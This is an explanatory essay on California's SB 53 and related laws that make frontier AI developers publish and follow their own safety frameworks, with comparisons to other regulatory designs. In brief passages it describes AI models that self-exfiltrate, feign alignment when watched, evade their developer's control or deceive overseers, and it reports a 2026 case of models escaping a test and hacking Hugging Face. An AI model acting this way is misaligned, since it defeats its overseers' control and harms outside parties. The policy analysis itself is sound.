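# Laws that make AI developers publish and follow their own safety frameworks

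## Safety frameworks and how they entered the law

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it will test its models for catastrophic risk and what it will do about the results. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. In September 2025, California became the first American state to require them by law, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers many of the same topics.

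The laws apply only to the handful of companies that build the largest models, known as frontier models, and cover only extreme harm. In California that means a risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Each company must publish a framework and follow it, but largely decides what goes into it. California's statute does not specify which standards or methods a framework must contain, but it does hold a company to whatever it has written (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*).

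A rule of this kind is a *self-set standard*, which means that the firm that must meet it sets its content and the state can enforce it. Someone else sets an *outside standard*, such as a legislature, an agency, a court or a standards body. Building codes are outside standards because the builder doesn't set the limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household stair in California, which may be at most 7.5 inches high.

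### What a framework contains

Most frameworks consist of conditional promises. If a model turns out to have some dangerous ability, the developer will put certain protections in place before going further. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reproduces a typical promise from OpenAI's framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A model reaches OpenAI's "High" capability threshold if it could give a novice (someone with only a basic technical background) real help, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give, in making a known biological or chemical weapon. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

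OpenAI wrote every part of that rule. It picked the novice and the 2021 baseline, and it judges when the risk is small enough. A developer can therefore comply with its framework even if the framework is inadequate. *Compliance* means that the developer did what its framework says, which here means that OpenAI tested the model and held it back until it judged the safeguards sufficient. *Adequacy* means that following the framework would keep the risk acceptably low.

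METR compared the twelve frameworks that developers had published by December 2025 and counted how many contained each of nine components.

| Component | What the developer sets out | Frameworks with it (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | The level of dangerous ability that calls for new safeguards | 9 |
| Full elicitation | How testers will draw out everything a model can do, so that results do not understate it | 7 |
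| Timing of evaluations | When and how often tests take place | 9 |
| Security of model weights | How the company will stop thieves from copying the trained model | 11 |
| Deployment safeguards | How it will stop users from exploiting a dangerous ability | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | When it will hold back a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | When it will stop building a model | 8 |
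| Accountability | Who, inside or outside the company, oversees all this | 12 |
| Updating | How the company will revise the framework | 12 |

The figures measure only whether a framework includes a component, which is an easy test to pass. Even so, three of the twelve frameworks (those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA) have no capability thresholds, the component that triggers the others.

Developers also choose which dangers to cover. METR found that the three most common are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some companies add others, such as a model that copies itself across servers, or one that pretends to share its developers' goals when they are watching but otherwise pursues its own. Cohere's framework instead deals mostly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.

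### From company policy to the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens. Level 1 was for models that clearly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic put its then-current model, Claude 2, at Level 2, for systems with early signs of dangerous ability. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or show a low level of autonomy. Each level had its own measures for securing and releasing models, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever it could not meet them.

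Anthropic had not yet defined Level 4, but it committed to doing so before training a Level 3 model. It described the whole exercise as "building the airplane while flying it", and thus expected from the start to rewrite its framework. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, dates from February 24, 2026, according to a copy of Anthropic's update log on Longterm Wiki.

Governments took up the idea in May 2024, when sixteen companies, among them Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed at a summit in Seoul to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in France. Each company would use its framework to name the thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and explain how it had chosen them, with input from its home government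 "as appropriate". If no safeguard could keep a risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. Companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why, an arrangement that reappears in SB 53.

The commitments were voluntary, with no penalty for breaking them. Four more companies joined later. Most of the best-known developers published frameworks, but others fell short. According to METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarized its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

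### The veto of SB 1047

Meanwhile, California's legislature had been working on a stricter bill, SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. According to a later staff analysis dated September 11, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), SB 1047 would have made developers adopt safety protocols before training a large model, keep the ability to shut it down, and hire outside auditors. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have issued guidance and set standards for the auditors, so much of what developers had to do would have been decided outside the company.

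The bill passed easily despite heavy opposition from technology trade groups and several of California's members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, writing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic uses of a large system, and he wanted rules based on evidence about where the technology was heading. He did not reject regulation altogether, and wrote that bad actors must face clear and enforceable consequences.

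Newsom then asked the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group on the subject. Its final report, the *California Report*, appeared on June 17, 2025. The report backed no particular bill but recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

The "trust" half was disclosure. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, but the report found that they shared little of what they knew. In a 2024 index, major developers scored an average of 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness about safeguards. The report therefore favored requiring companies to publish information, "informed by clear standards developed by policymakers". The "verify" half was independent checking. The report cited oil companies, which had not fully shared with the public their industry's own research predicting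 climate damage, and concluded that transparency is often insufficient unless outsiders can test what a company says.

### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

Wiener had introduced SB 53 early in 2025 and revised it to follow the report. From the outset it was a much smaller bill than SB 1047. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the provisions that SB 53 left out, including the shutdown requirement, the duties that applied before training, and fines that could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used, or 30 percent for violations after the first. SB 53 did not resolve Newsom's complaint about size. It kept a threshold based on computing power and gained a revenue test, and trade groups continued to object that small companies can build dangerous models too.

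In July 2025 the Assembly committee had the bill amended again, to require annual independent audits from 2030, a date chosen to give an auditing industry time to grow. The committee's staff analysis of July 16, *SB 53* (2025), argued that the public should no more rely on developers' assessments of themselves than a teacher would let students grade their own exams. The September amendments deleted the audits. An auditor would have reported whether the company had substantially complied with its framework, and where the framework was too unclear to tell. Identifying unclear passages would have been useful, since it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague promise. But the auditor would not have had to assess whether the framework was good enough.

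The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. In the July text, the $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly broke the law, created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe, and had done the same before. A first offense of that gravity carried at most $1 million, and lesser violations carried at most $100,000 or $10,000, with 30 days to fix a first minor one. The final text replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, scaled to severity. This lowered the maximum for repeated grave violations and raised it for lesser ones. The trade groups objected to the increase, calling $1 million excessive for "a possible paperwork error". That amount is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any developer that must publish a framework.

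SB 53 forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a company's compliance with its own framework. Lawmakers added an exemption for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

Some smaller edits also affect who sets the standard. The July text required a developer to describe its testing and safeguards "in specific detail", while the final text requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. The July text would also have required a company to notify the Attorney General when a model first crossed one of the company's own danger thresholds, a duty the final text dropped. The revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million. One edit made the bill stricter by adding "comply with" to the July requirement that a developer write, implement and publish its framework. The committee's September analysis lists a developer's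 failure to comply with its own framework among the violations that can bring a fine.

From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours ("New York RAISE Act", The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 ("Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI", July 2026). Companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, commit to defining measurable risk tiers for their models.

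### Three objections

Laws of this design face three objections. The most basic is that developers define their own obligations. A company that earns money by releasing a model also decides what would make the model too dangerous to release. The Oxford *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) warns that companies may underestimate risks, intentionally or not, to stay below a threshold.

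Critics can also object that a developer may weaken its obligations by revising its framework. SB 53 allows this as long as the developer publishes the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of a material change. A developer could therefore lawfully remove an inconvenient commitment before breaking it.

The last objection is that the regulator can check whether a company has followed its framework but not whether the framework is good enough. SB 53 sets no standard for adequacy, so an official who thought a threshold was far too high would have no grounds in the statute to object if the company had published it and kept to it.

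## What California's law requires developers to write and follow

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts nearly all of its rules on safety frameworks in section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code. The section first requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish on its website a framework for its frontier models. A large frontier developer is a company that passes the $500 million revenue test, counting its affiliates, and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count toward that threshold, so a developer cannot stay under it by splitting the work into stages.

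The statute defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". To count as catastrophic, a risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must come from a model doing one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
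- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form do not count.

### The ten subjects of a framework

The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects.

| Subject | What the developer decides | What comes from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Which ones to build into the framework, if any | The standards themselves |
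| Capability thresholds | Which abilities count as dangerous, and how to test for them | The definition of catastrophic risk |
| Safeguards | Which protections follow from which test results | The definition of catastrophic risk |
| Decisions to release a model or use it extensively in-house | How to review the test results and the adequacy of the safeguards | Nothing |
| Outside assessors | Whom to bring in, how often and for what | The definition of catastrophic risk |
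| Updates | What prompts a revision, and how much a model must change before it needs a new public report | Nothing |
| Security of unreleased model weights | Which measures to take against theft and tampering | Nothing |
| Critical safety incidents | How to spot them and respond | The definition of a critical safety incident |
| Internal governance | Who makes sure that staff follow the framework | Nothing |
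| Internal use of models | How to manage the risk, including from a model that gets around oversight | The definition of catastrophic risk |

The law leaves decisions about release, updates, security and governance entirely to the developer. The other six subjects refer to something the developer did not write, but this constrains it very little. The definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers the thresholds cover, but the developer decides how high to set them. A developer can also describe its approach to incorporating outside standards without committing to adopt any.

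A developer must describe how it "approaches" using third parties to assess its models, so it could meet this requirement by writing that it seldom uses them. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seems to have understood the bill this way in September 2025, when its staff wrote that developers would have to explain "whether and how" they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks.

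The item on release decisions requires a company to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its safeguards before a release. A company can do this by naming the committee that meets and the evidence it considers, without arguing that the safeguards are good enough. Singer and Phillips-Robins say the framework must explain why the company believes its safeguards are adequate, which is more than the text requires.

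A developer must publish a separate report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. The item on updates in its own framework explains how it decides when a modification is substantial, so the developer helps to define when the law requires it to report.

Supporters and critics of SB 53 largely agree about how much it leaves developers to decide. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) praises the law for preserving "flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". Stanford Law School's critical essay *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) points out that the law does not define an adequate risk assessment, require any particular test, or stop a company from releasing a model that has failed the company's own tests. However, if the company has promised in its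 framework to hold back such a model, releasing it breaks the law because it breaks that promise.

### Reports on each model

A developer must publish the separate report, called a transparency report, before or when it releases the model. In it, a large developer must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments under the framework, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow the framework. The developer can publish the report as a section of a system card or model card, the longer document that companies usually publish with a new model.

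Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that their own staff use. They must do this every three months unless they specify another "reasonable schedule". The summaries stay confidential.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't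 count.

These definitions are narrow enough to miss serious events. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), SB 53 did not cover the hack, and Wiener called that a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but has since asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

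### Revisions and redactions

A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a company that reviews it and decides to change nothing has complied. Singer and Phillips-Robins overstate this requirement when they describe it as a duty to update every year.

A developer can make a "material modification" to its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish a justification. The statute sets no standard for that justification, so a sentence about commercial pressure might be enough.

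A developer has 30 days after modifying its framework to publish the new version, so it can apparently work under that version for a month before the public sees it. The law does not make clear whether the developer can rely on the new version during that time. Suppose a developer weakens its framework on March 1, releases a model on March 10 that the old version would have barred, and publishes the new version on March 31. The developer would argue that it followed the framework in force on the release date. The Attorney General could reply that the law requires a developer to publish and comply with the same document, so an unpublished revision does not yet count. The Attorney General's reading fits the purpose of a disclosure law better, but the developer's fits the 30-day allowance.

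Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. This applies to any part of the framework, including its thresholds. Developers must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies. SB 53 has no such clause, so the state must rely on its general investigative powers. It used those powers in September 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of incidents involving its models, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

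### False statements and penalties

SB 53 bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It also bans such statements about following a framework, but only for large frontier developers. Both bans exempt statements made reasonably and in good faith.

One reader of the online guide *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* guessed that, under these bans, a company's good faith would be hard to disprove in court. The Attorney General may not need to disprove it, because a sincere statement must also be reasonable. Another reader worried that companies would protect themselves by saying less about catastrophic risk. The guide's author replied that the law requires them to publish their frameworks and risk assessments anyway. This is true, but companies can still stay silent about the subject in interviews and blog posts.

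The exemption covers only statements, so it does not excuse a company that breaks its framework by honest mistake. Trade groups asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, but the final text does not include that period.

A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish or send a "compliant document", making a banned statement, not reporting an incident, or not following its own framework. Smaller companies that train a frontier model must also publish basic information, report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the penalty section does not apply to them.

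Only the Attorney General can bring a case under SB 53. Stanford Law School notes that people harmed by a violation cannot sue, and that the Attorney General has hundreds of other priorities. The penalty section mentions only monetary remedies, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General ask a court to order a company to stop.

### A hypothetical developer with a weak framework

A hypothetical company is large enough for SB 53 to apply, and its framework covers all ten subjects. For biological weapons, it sets a single, very high threshold. The company will add safeguards once a model can guide a person with no scientific training through every step of making and releasing a pandemic virus, with no other help and no errors. The company writes that it rarely uses outside evaluators.

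The company then tests a new model, which falls short of the threshold but gives trained biologists help they could otherwise get only from a weapons specialist. The company summarizes these results in its transparency report, states that no outsider took part in the testing, adds no safeguards and releases the model.

The company appears to have met every duty in section 22757.12. It described its approach to each subject, did what it had written, and reported the results. If it reviews the framework once a year and sends its summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, it will continue to comply. It would break the law if, for example, it skipped a test it had promised in the framework. A rival that skipped a promised test would face a penalty even if its framework were much stricter.

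Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) goes further, arguing that a company could write, in effect, that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. This probably overstates the gap. The statute defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" those risks, so a document without protocols arguably isn't a framework and wouldn't satisfy the law. The earlier hypothetical company is more likely to comply because it has a test, a threshold and safeguards, even though the threshold is so high that the safeguards may never apply.

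According to the same critique, SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk even after identifying one in a model already in use. The law's text supports this claim. The company must describe its approach to applying safeguards and follow that description, but no clause separately requires it to act on a danger it has found.

The Attorney General could still try to argue that the threshold itself breaks the law. The law requires the framework to cover thresholds for identifying abilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk", and defines catastrophic risk to include expert-level help with a biological weapon. The company's model already gives such help but falls below the threshold, so the threshold does not identify an ability the statute describes. The legislature also instructed courts to construe the act liberally to achieve its purposes, and declared that the public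 needs "standardized, and objective" reporting.

A court would probably side with the company. The clause concerns thresholds "used by the large frontier developer" and requires the developer only to describe how it approaches defining them. The bill's history also supports this reading, since lawmakers dropped the words "in specific detail" and the committee's staff wrote that the bill prescribed no particular standards. The legislature also declared that safety would "depend in part on" developers taking due care, which suggests it did not think the act itself required that care.

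The ban on misleading statements is a bigger danger to the company. If its chief executive announced that the model posed no serious biological risk, the test results would contradict the claim, and the company would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. The company could avoid this by stating openly that the model gives specialist-level help, which is below the company's threshold. A company can therefore have a weak framework without violating the ban, as long as it doesn't present the framework as a strong one.

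SB 53 adds to a developer's existing duties without replacing any, so other laws could apply too. Kumayama, Levi and colleagues (2025) warn in the law firm Skadden's guide, *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*, that a published framework may also be subject to California's False Advertising Law. That law would have the same limit if the company is frank. Kumayama and colleagues add that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm. If someone used the model in an attack, the victims would have to rely on whatever claims they already had under ordinary law.

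An employee could also report that the threshold was far too high. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even when the company has broken no rule. The Attorney General could then pass the report to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but would have no violation of SB 53 to prosecute. An outside evaluator would have less protection, because the September 2025 amendments removed contractors from these provisions.

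### What remains unsettled

Suppose the hypothetical company later changes "rarely" to "never" in its sentence about outside evaluators. SB 53 does not define "material modification", so it is unclear whether the company must publish a justification. A sensible test would be whether the edit changes what the company has to do, not just the framework's wording. By that test the edit is material, because the old sentence allowed some outside evaluation and the new one rules it out. The company might answer that neither version required it to use an evaluator.

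The law is harder to apply when a company reinterprets its framework without editing it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its framework required. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected that reading but also called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. A clarification that narrows a commitment has the same effect as a material modification, but it is unclear whether the 30-day rule applies, because the framework itself has not changed.

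The statute also does not explain how to count violations, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as violating one's own framework "remains legally unclear". *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project made a second accusation in September 2026, that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing. If a hypothetical company left out three promised assessments for each of two models, a court could count one violation for the broken commitment, two for the deficient reports or six for the missing assessments. The maximum penalty would then be $1 million, $2 million or $6 million, respectively.

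No California agency has clear authority under SB 53 to settle these questions by regulation. The Department of Technology will advise the legislature each year on whether to update three definitions that determine who the law covers, and the Office of Emergency Services can make rules only about accepting federal incident reporting in place of the state's. A binding answer has to come from the legislature, or from a court after the Attorney General sues. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists broader powers in New York, where regulators can write rules to shape how the RAISE Act works and penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

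Private plaintiffs might also be able to bring such questions to court. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that they can use California's Unfair Competition Law to enforce AB 2013, another of the state's disclosure laws, which covers AI training data. It is uncertain whether they could do the same for SB 53. The act preserves existing remedies, which favors the plaintiffs, but it allows only the Attorney General to sue for its penalties. Even if a court allowed such a suit, the plaintiffs would need to show a violation, and the hypothetical company has probably not committed one.

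## How self-written standards differ from other kinds of regulation

A law that makes a company publish and follow its own safety rules is one of several ways to regulate a dangerous activity. The main alternatives differ in who writes the rules, who approves them and who enforces them.

| Design | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Who enforces them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | The company or its industry | Nobody outside the industry | The company or its industry | The Seoul commitments |
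| Publish-and-follow law | The company | Nobody | The state | SB 53 |
| Management-based regulation | The company, using the state's criteria for a plan | Often nobody in advance, but inspectors can later reject a plan | The state, sometimes with private auditors | American food-safety plans |
| Enforced self-regulation | The company | A state agency | The company's own inspectors, with the state behind them | Braithwaite's 1982 proposal |
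| Fixed standards | The state or a standards body | The same body | The state | The maximum height of a stair |

Voluntary self-regulation has a real advantage because insiders know where to look for problems. *Enforced Self-Regulation* (Braithwaite, 1982) describes an Australian drug factory whose American parent company sent inspectors twice a year. Usually three came, unannounced, and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew in advance. But a company that is good at finding problems may not be willing to fix them. Braithwaite expected companies to follow advice that saved money or cost nothing, but usually to ignore advice that cost more.

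Under fixed standards, the government, rather than the company, decides what the company must do or achieve. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides these standards into technology standards, which tell companies what equipment or methods to use, and performance standards, which set a result and let companies decide how to reach it. Technology standards work best when companies operate in similar ways and their methods change slowly. Performance standards require a result that the government can measure at reasonable cost.

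Where neither kind is practical, Coglianese and Lazer see a role for management-based regulation, which makes companies plan how to reach a public goal. Frontier AI is a fairly good candidate for it because AI methods change quickly and nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe the way an inspector measures smoke from a chimney. The fit is imperfect because only a handful of companies build the largest models, and they work in broadly similar ways, whereas one American rule on chemical accidents covers more than 25,000 facilities.

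American food-safety law shows how a management-based rule works. A meat processor must list the hazards at each stage of production, choose the points where it can control them, set a limit for each point, and record whether it stays within the limits. The processor picks the limits, much as an AI developer picks its capability thresholds. However, an inspector can find fault with the plan itself. In 2000 and 2001 the US Department of Agriculture closely reviewed 47 meat and poultry plants and found significant violations at 44 of them. In 42 cases the plant had not fully analyzed its hazards. California's Attorney General would struggle to bring an equivalent case, because SB 53 only requires a developer to describe how it approaches its risks.

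The USDA also tested meat for *Salmonella* and *E. coli* against its own limits, so the processors' plans were never the only standard. In 2001, however, a federal appeals court ruled that the *Salmonella* limits exceeded the department's authority, because they partly measured contamination already on the meat when it reached the plant.

Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation would give the state more control at the start. Each company would write rules for its own circumstances. After hearing from citizens' groups, an agency would approve the rules or send them back as too lax. The company would then pay for an independent team of internal inspectors. If managers overruled the team, its director would have to tell the agency or face criminal liability. Ayres and Braithwaite expanded the proposal in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992).

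Under Braithwaite's proposal, a company that broke its own rules would also break the law. Braithwaite admitted that this might sound radical, but pointed out that an agency would not approve rules that fell below the legislature's minimum standards. SB 53 also punishes companies for breaking their own rules, but it sets no minimum standards for those rules and doesn't require an agency to approve them.

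These designs overlap. Coglianese and Lazer treat advance approval as one option within management-based regulation, and note that Canada required it for fish processors' safety plans while the United States did not. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) favor management-based regulation for AI, but their version could include outside audits and, for tools with a bad record, a regulator's approval of the company's plan.

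### Why companies might write weak plans

Coglianese and Lazer use a simple model to show when a planning law will work. A company first decides whether to make a plan, which costs *Cp*, and then whether to carry it out, which brings a payoff *M*. The payoff can be negative, and until the planning is done, the company knows only the payoff's expected value, *E(M)*. Without regulation, the company will plan if *E(M)* is greater than *Cp*, and will carry out the plan if *M* turns out to be greater than zero.

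A regulator can change these decisions with two penalties, one for failing to plan and one for failing to carry out the plan. Which of them it needs depends on the company's own interests:

- If planning and carrying out the plan both pay, no law is necessary.
- If planning looks like a waste of money but the plan would turn out to be profitable, the regulator only has to require planning.
- If planning pays but the plan turns out to be costly, the regulator has to make the company carry it out.
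- If neither pays, the regulator has to require both.

Massachusetts based its Toxics Use Reduction Act on the second case. Factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must plan how to use less, and a state-authorized planner must certify the plan, but the factories don't have to follow it. In one survey, about 80 percent said they had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. Coglianese and Lazer think the last case is the most common. Many AI safeguards probably fall into that case too, since testing costs money and holding back a model costs much more.

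A duty to follow a plan can also discourage planning. In an example from the same article, a company sees a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a way to save $1 million, so it will plan if planning costs less than the expected gain of $100,000. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that planning will reveal a measure that helps only the public, and the regulator will then make the company spend $2 million on it, planning adds an expected loss of $200,000. The company is then better off not planning.

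SB 53 requires developers to have a framework, but a developer could still write a weak one, as the earlier hypothetical company did. Coglianese and Lazer predict that if a regulator cannot evaluate companies' planning, the companies will probably produce plans that "minimize the firms' costs rather than maximize net societal benefits". The model leaves out some things that could push a developer toward a stronger framework, such as the personal convictions of its staff. SB 53 also makes frameworks public, so customers and critics can compare them, while Massachusetts keeps its factories' plans confidential.

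### What planning laws have achieved

The best quantitative evidence comes from pollution regulation. During the 1990s, 14 American states began requiring factories to plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) tracked just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared those under the new laws with the rest. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. Bennear's companion study, as reported in Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, found that these plants reduced their toxic chemicals by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants elsewhere.

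The comparison group makes this fairly strong evidence, because a national trend would have affected plants in both groups. But plants reported their own releases, and only above certain thresholds, so a plant that fell just below a threshold would disappear from the records even if it still polluted. A related analysis in EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004) found that this could account for up to 40 percent of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. That figure applies to one state's total, not to Bennear's estimate, but it is a reason to treat the 60,000 pounds with caution.

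Other programs did less well. Coglianese and Nash describe a voluntary federal program for metal finishers, which more than 300 firms joined. The firms reduced their environmental impact, but many of the improvements came before the program began in 1998. Coglianese and Nash also reviewed studies of management-based programs and found effects ranging from clearly positive to nonexistent. They concluded that such programs were unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main way of protecting the environment.

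The USDA found that *Salmonella* became about 10 to 60 percent less common, depending on the type of meat, after its food safety planning rule took effect. Coglianese and Lazer caution that these before-and-after figures don't control for other causes. USDA inspectors were in every plant and could see whether a company followed its plan, but they generally lacked the expertise to evaluate the plan's design. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought it might take them five more years to review every plan.

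These results apply only partly to AI. Researchers could measure toxic releases every year at thousands of plants, but catastrophes are so rare that several years without one would be little evidence of whether safety frameworks work. Factories could also save money by wasting fewer chemicals, so Bennear's study is good evidence that compulsory planning can lead companies to make cheap improvements, but much weaker evidence that it will lead them to make expensive ones.

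### Website privacy policies

California had already taken the same approach as SB 53 in its Online Privacy Protection Act of 2003, which requires commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy and follow it. The policy must list the kinds of information the site collects and the kinds of companies it shares them with. The act doesn't limit either, so a site can sell all the information it collects about visitors and still comply, as long as its policy discloses this. A 2013 amendment requires sites to disclose how they respond to a browser's "do not track" signal, but doesn't require them to honor it.

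Websites were already posting privacy policies before California passed the act, just as AI developers already had safety frameworks before SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, surveyed commercial websites for two reports titled *Privacy Online* (1998 and 2000). The share that disclosed anything about their privacy practices rose from 14 percent in 1998 to 88 percent in 2000. But in 2000, only 20 percent of the sites that collected personal information even partly followed all four of the FTC's basic principles (notice, choice, access and security).

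The FTC has done more than California to make companies keep these promises. Federal law bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and since the late 1990s the FTC has argued that a company deceives its customers when it breaks its own privacy policy. It has also held companies to vague promises. In 2001 the drug company Eli Lilly accidentally revealed the email addresses of 669 people who used its reminder service, many of them for reminders to take the antidepressant Prozac. Lilly had promised them confidentiality. The FTC argued that the promise was deceptive because Lilly had not taken appropriate measures to keep it, and Lilly settled in 2002.

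Solove and Hartzog (2014) argue in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* that such cases gradually produced something close to an outside standard. Nearly all ended in settlements, so courts decided very little. But companies' lawyers studied the settlements to learn what the FTC expected, and the FTC later developed basic protections that applied regardless of a company's policy. This is the most encouraging precedent for SB 53, since it suggests that a regulator that starts by enforcing companies' promises can end up with standards of its own.

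California's Attorney General would find this harder to do with safety frameworks. The FTC could go beyond broken promises because its statute also bans unfair practices. SB 53 has no such ban, and the nearest substitute is California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unfair practices. The FTC also had a steady supply of cases from thousands of companies, and most of those cases involved limited harm. The Attorney General has only a few developers to watch, and can't wait for a series of catastrophes to learn what a good framework should contain.

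The FTC also limited how companies could revise their privacy policies. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of the Hooked on Phonics reading program, which had rented out customers' information after promising not to. Gateway then rewrote its policy to allow rentals and applied the new policy to information it had already collected, which the FTC called unfair. This principle would be hard to apply to AI safety frameworks because it protects people who handed over their information relying on a promise. The public gives an AI developer nothing comparable in return for its framework, and weakening the framework mostly affects models the developer has not yet released.

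### Slavery statements and platform terms

Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 shows how little publication can achieve with weak enforcement. Companies that do business in the UK and have a turnover of at least £36 million must publish an annual statement on what they have done to keep slavery out of their operations and supply chains. The act suggested six topics for the statement but didn't require any of them, and it let a company state that it had taken no steps. Americans for Responsible Innovation fears that an AI developer could write much the same thing under SB 53, although SB 53 doesn't explicitly allow this as the British law did.

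In 2019 an independent review for the British government, led by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, estimated that about 40 percent of eligible companies were not complying with the duty at all, and found that others treated the statement as a formality. The review attributed much of this to the lack of penalties, since the government could only ask a court to order a company to publish. It recommended making the six topics compulsory and no longer letting companies report that they had done nothing.

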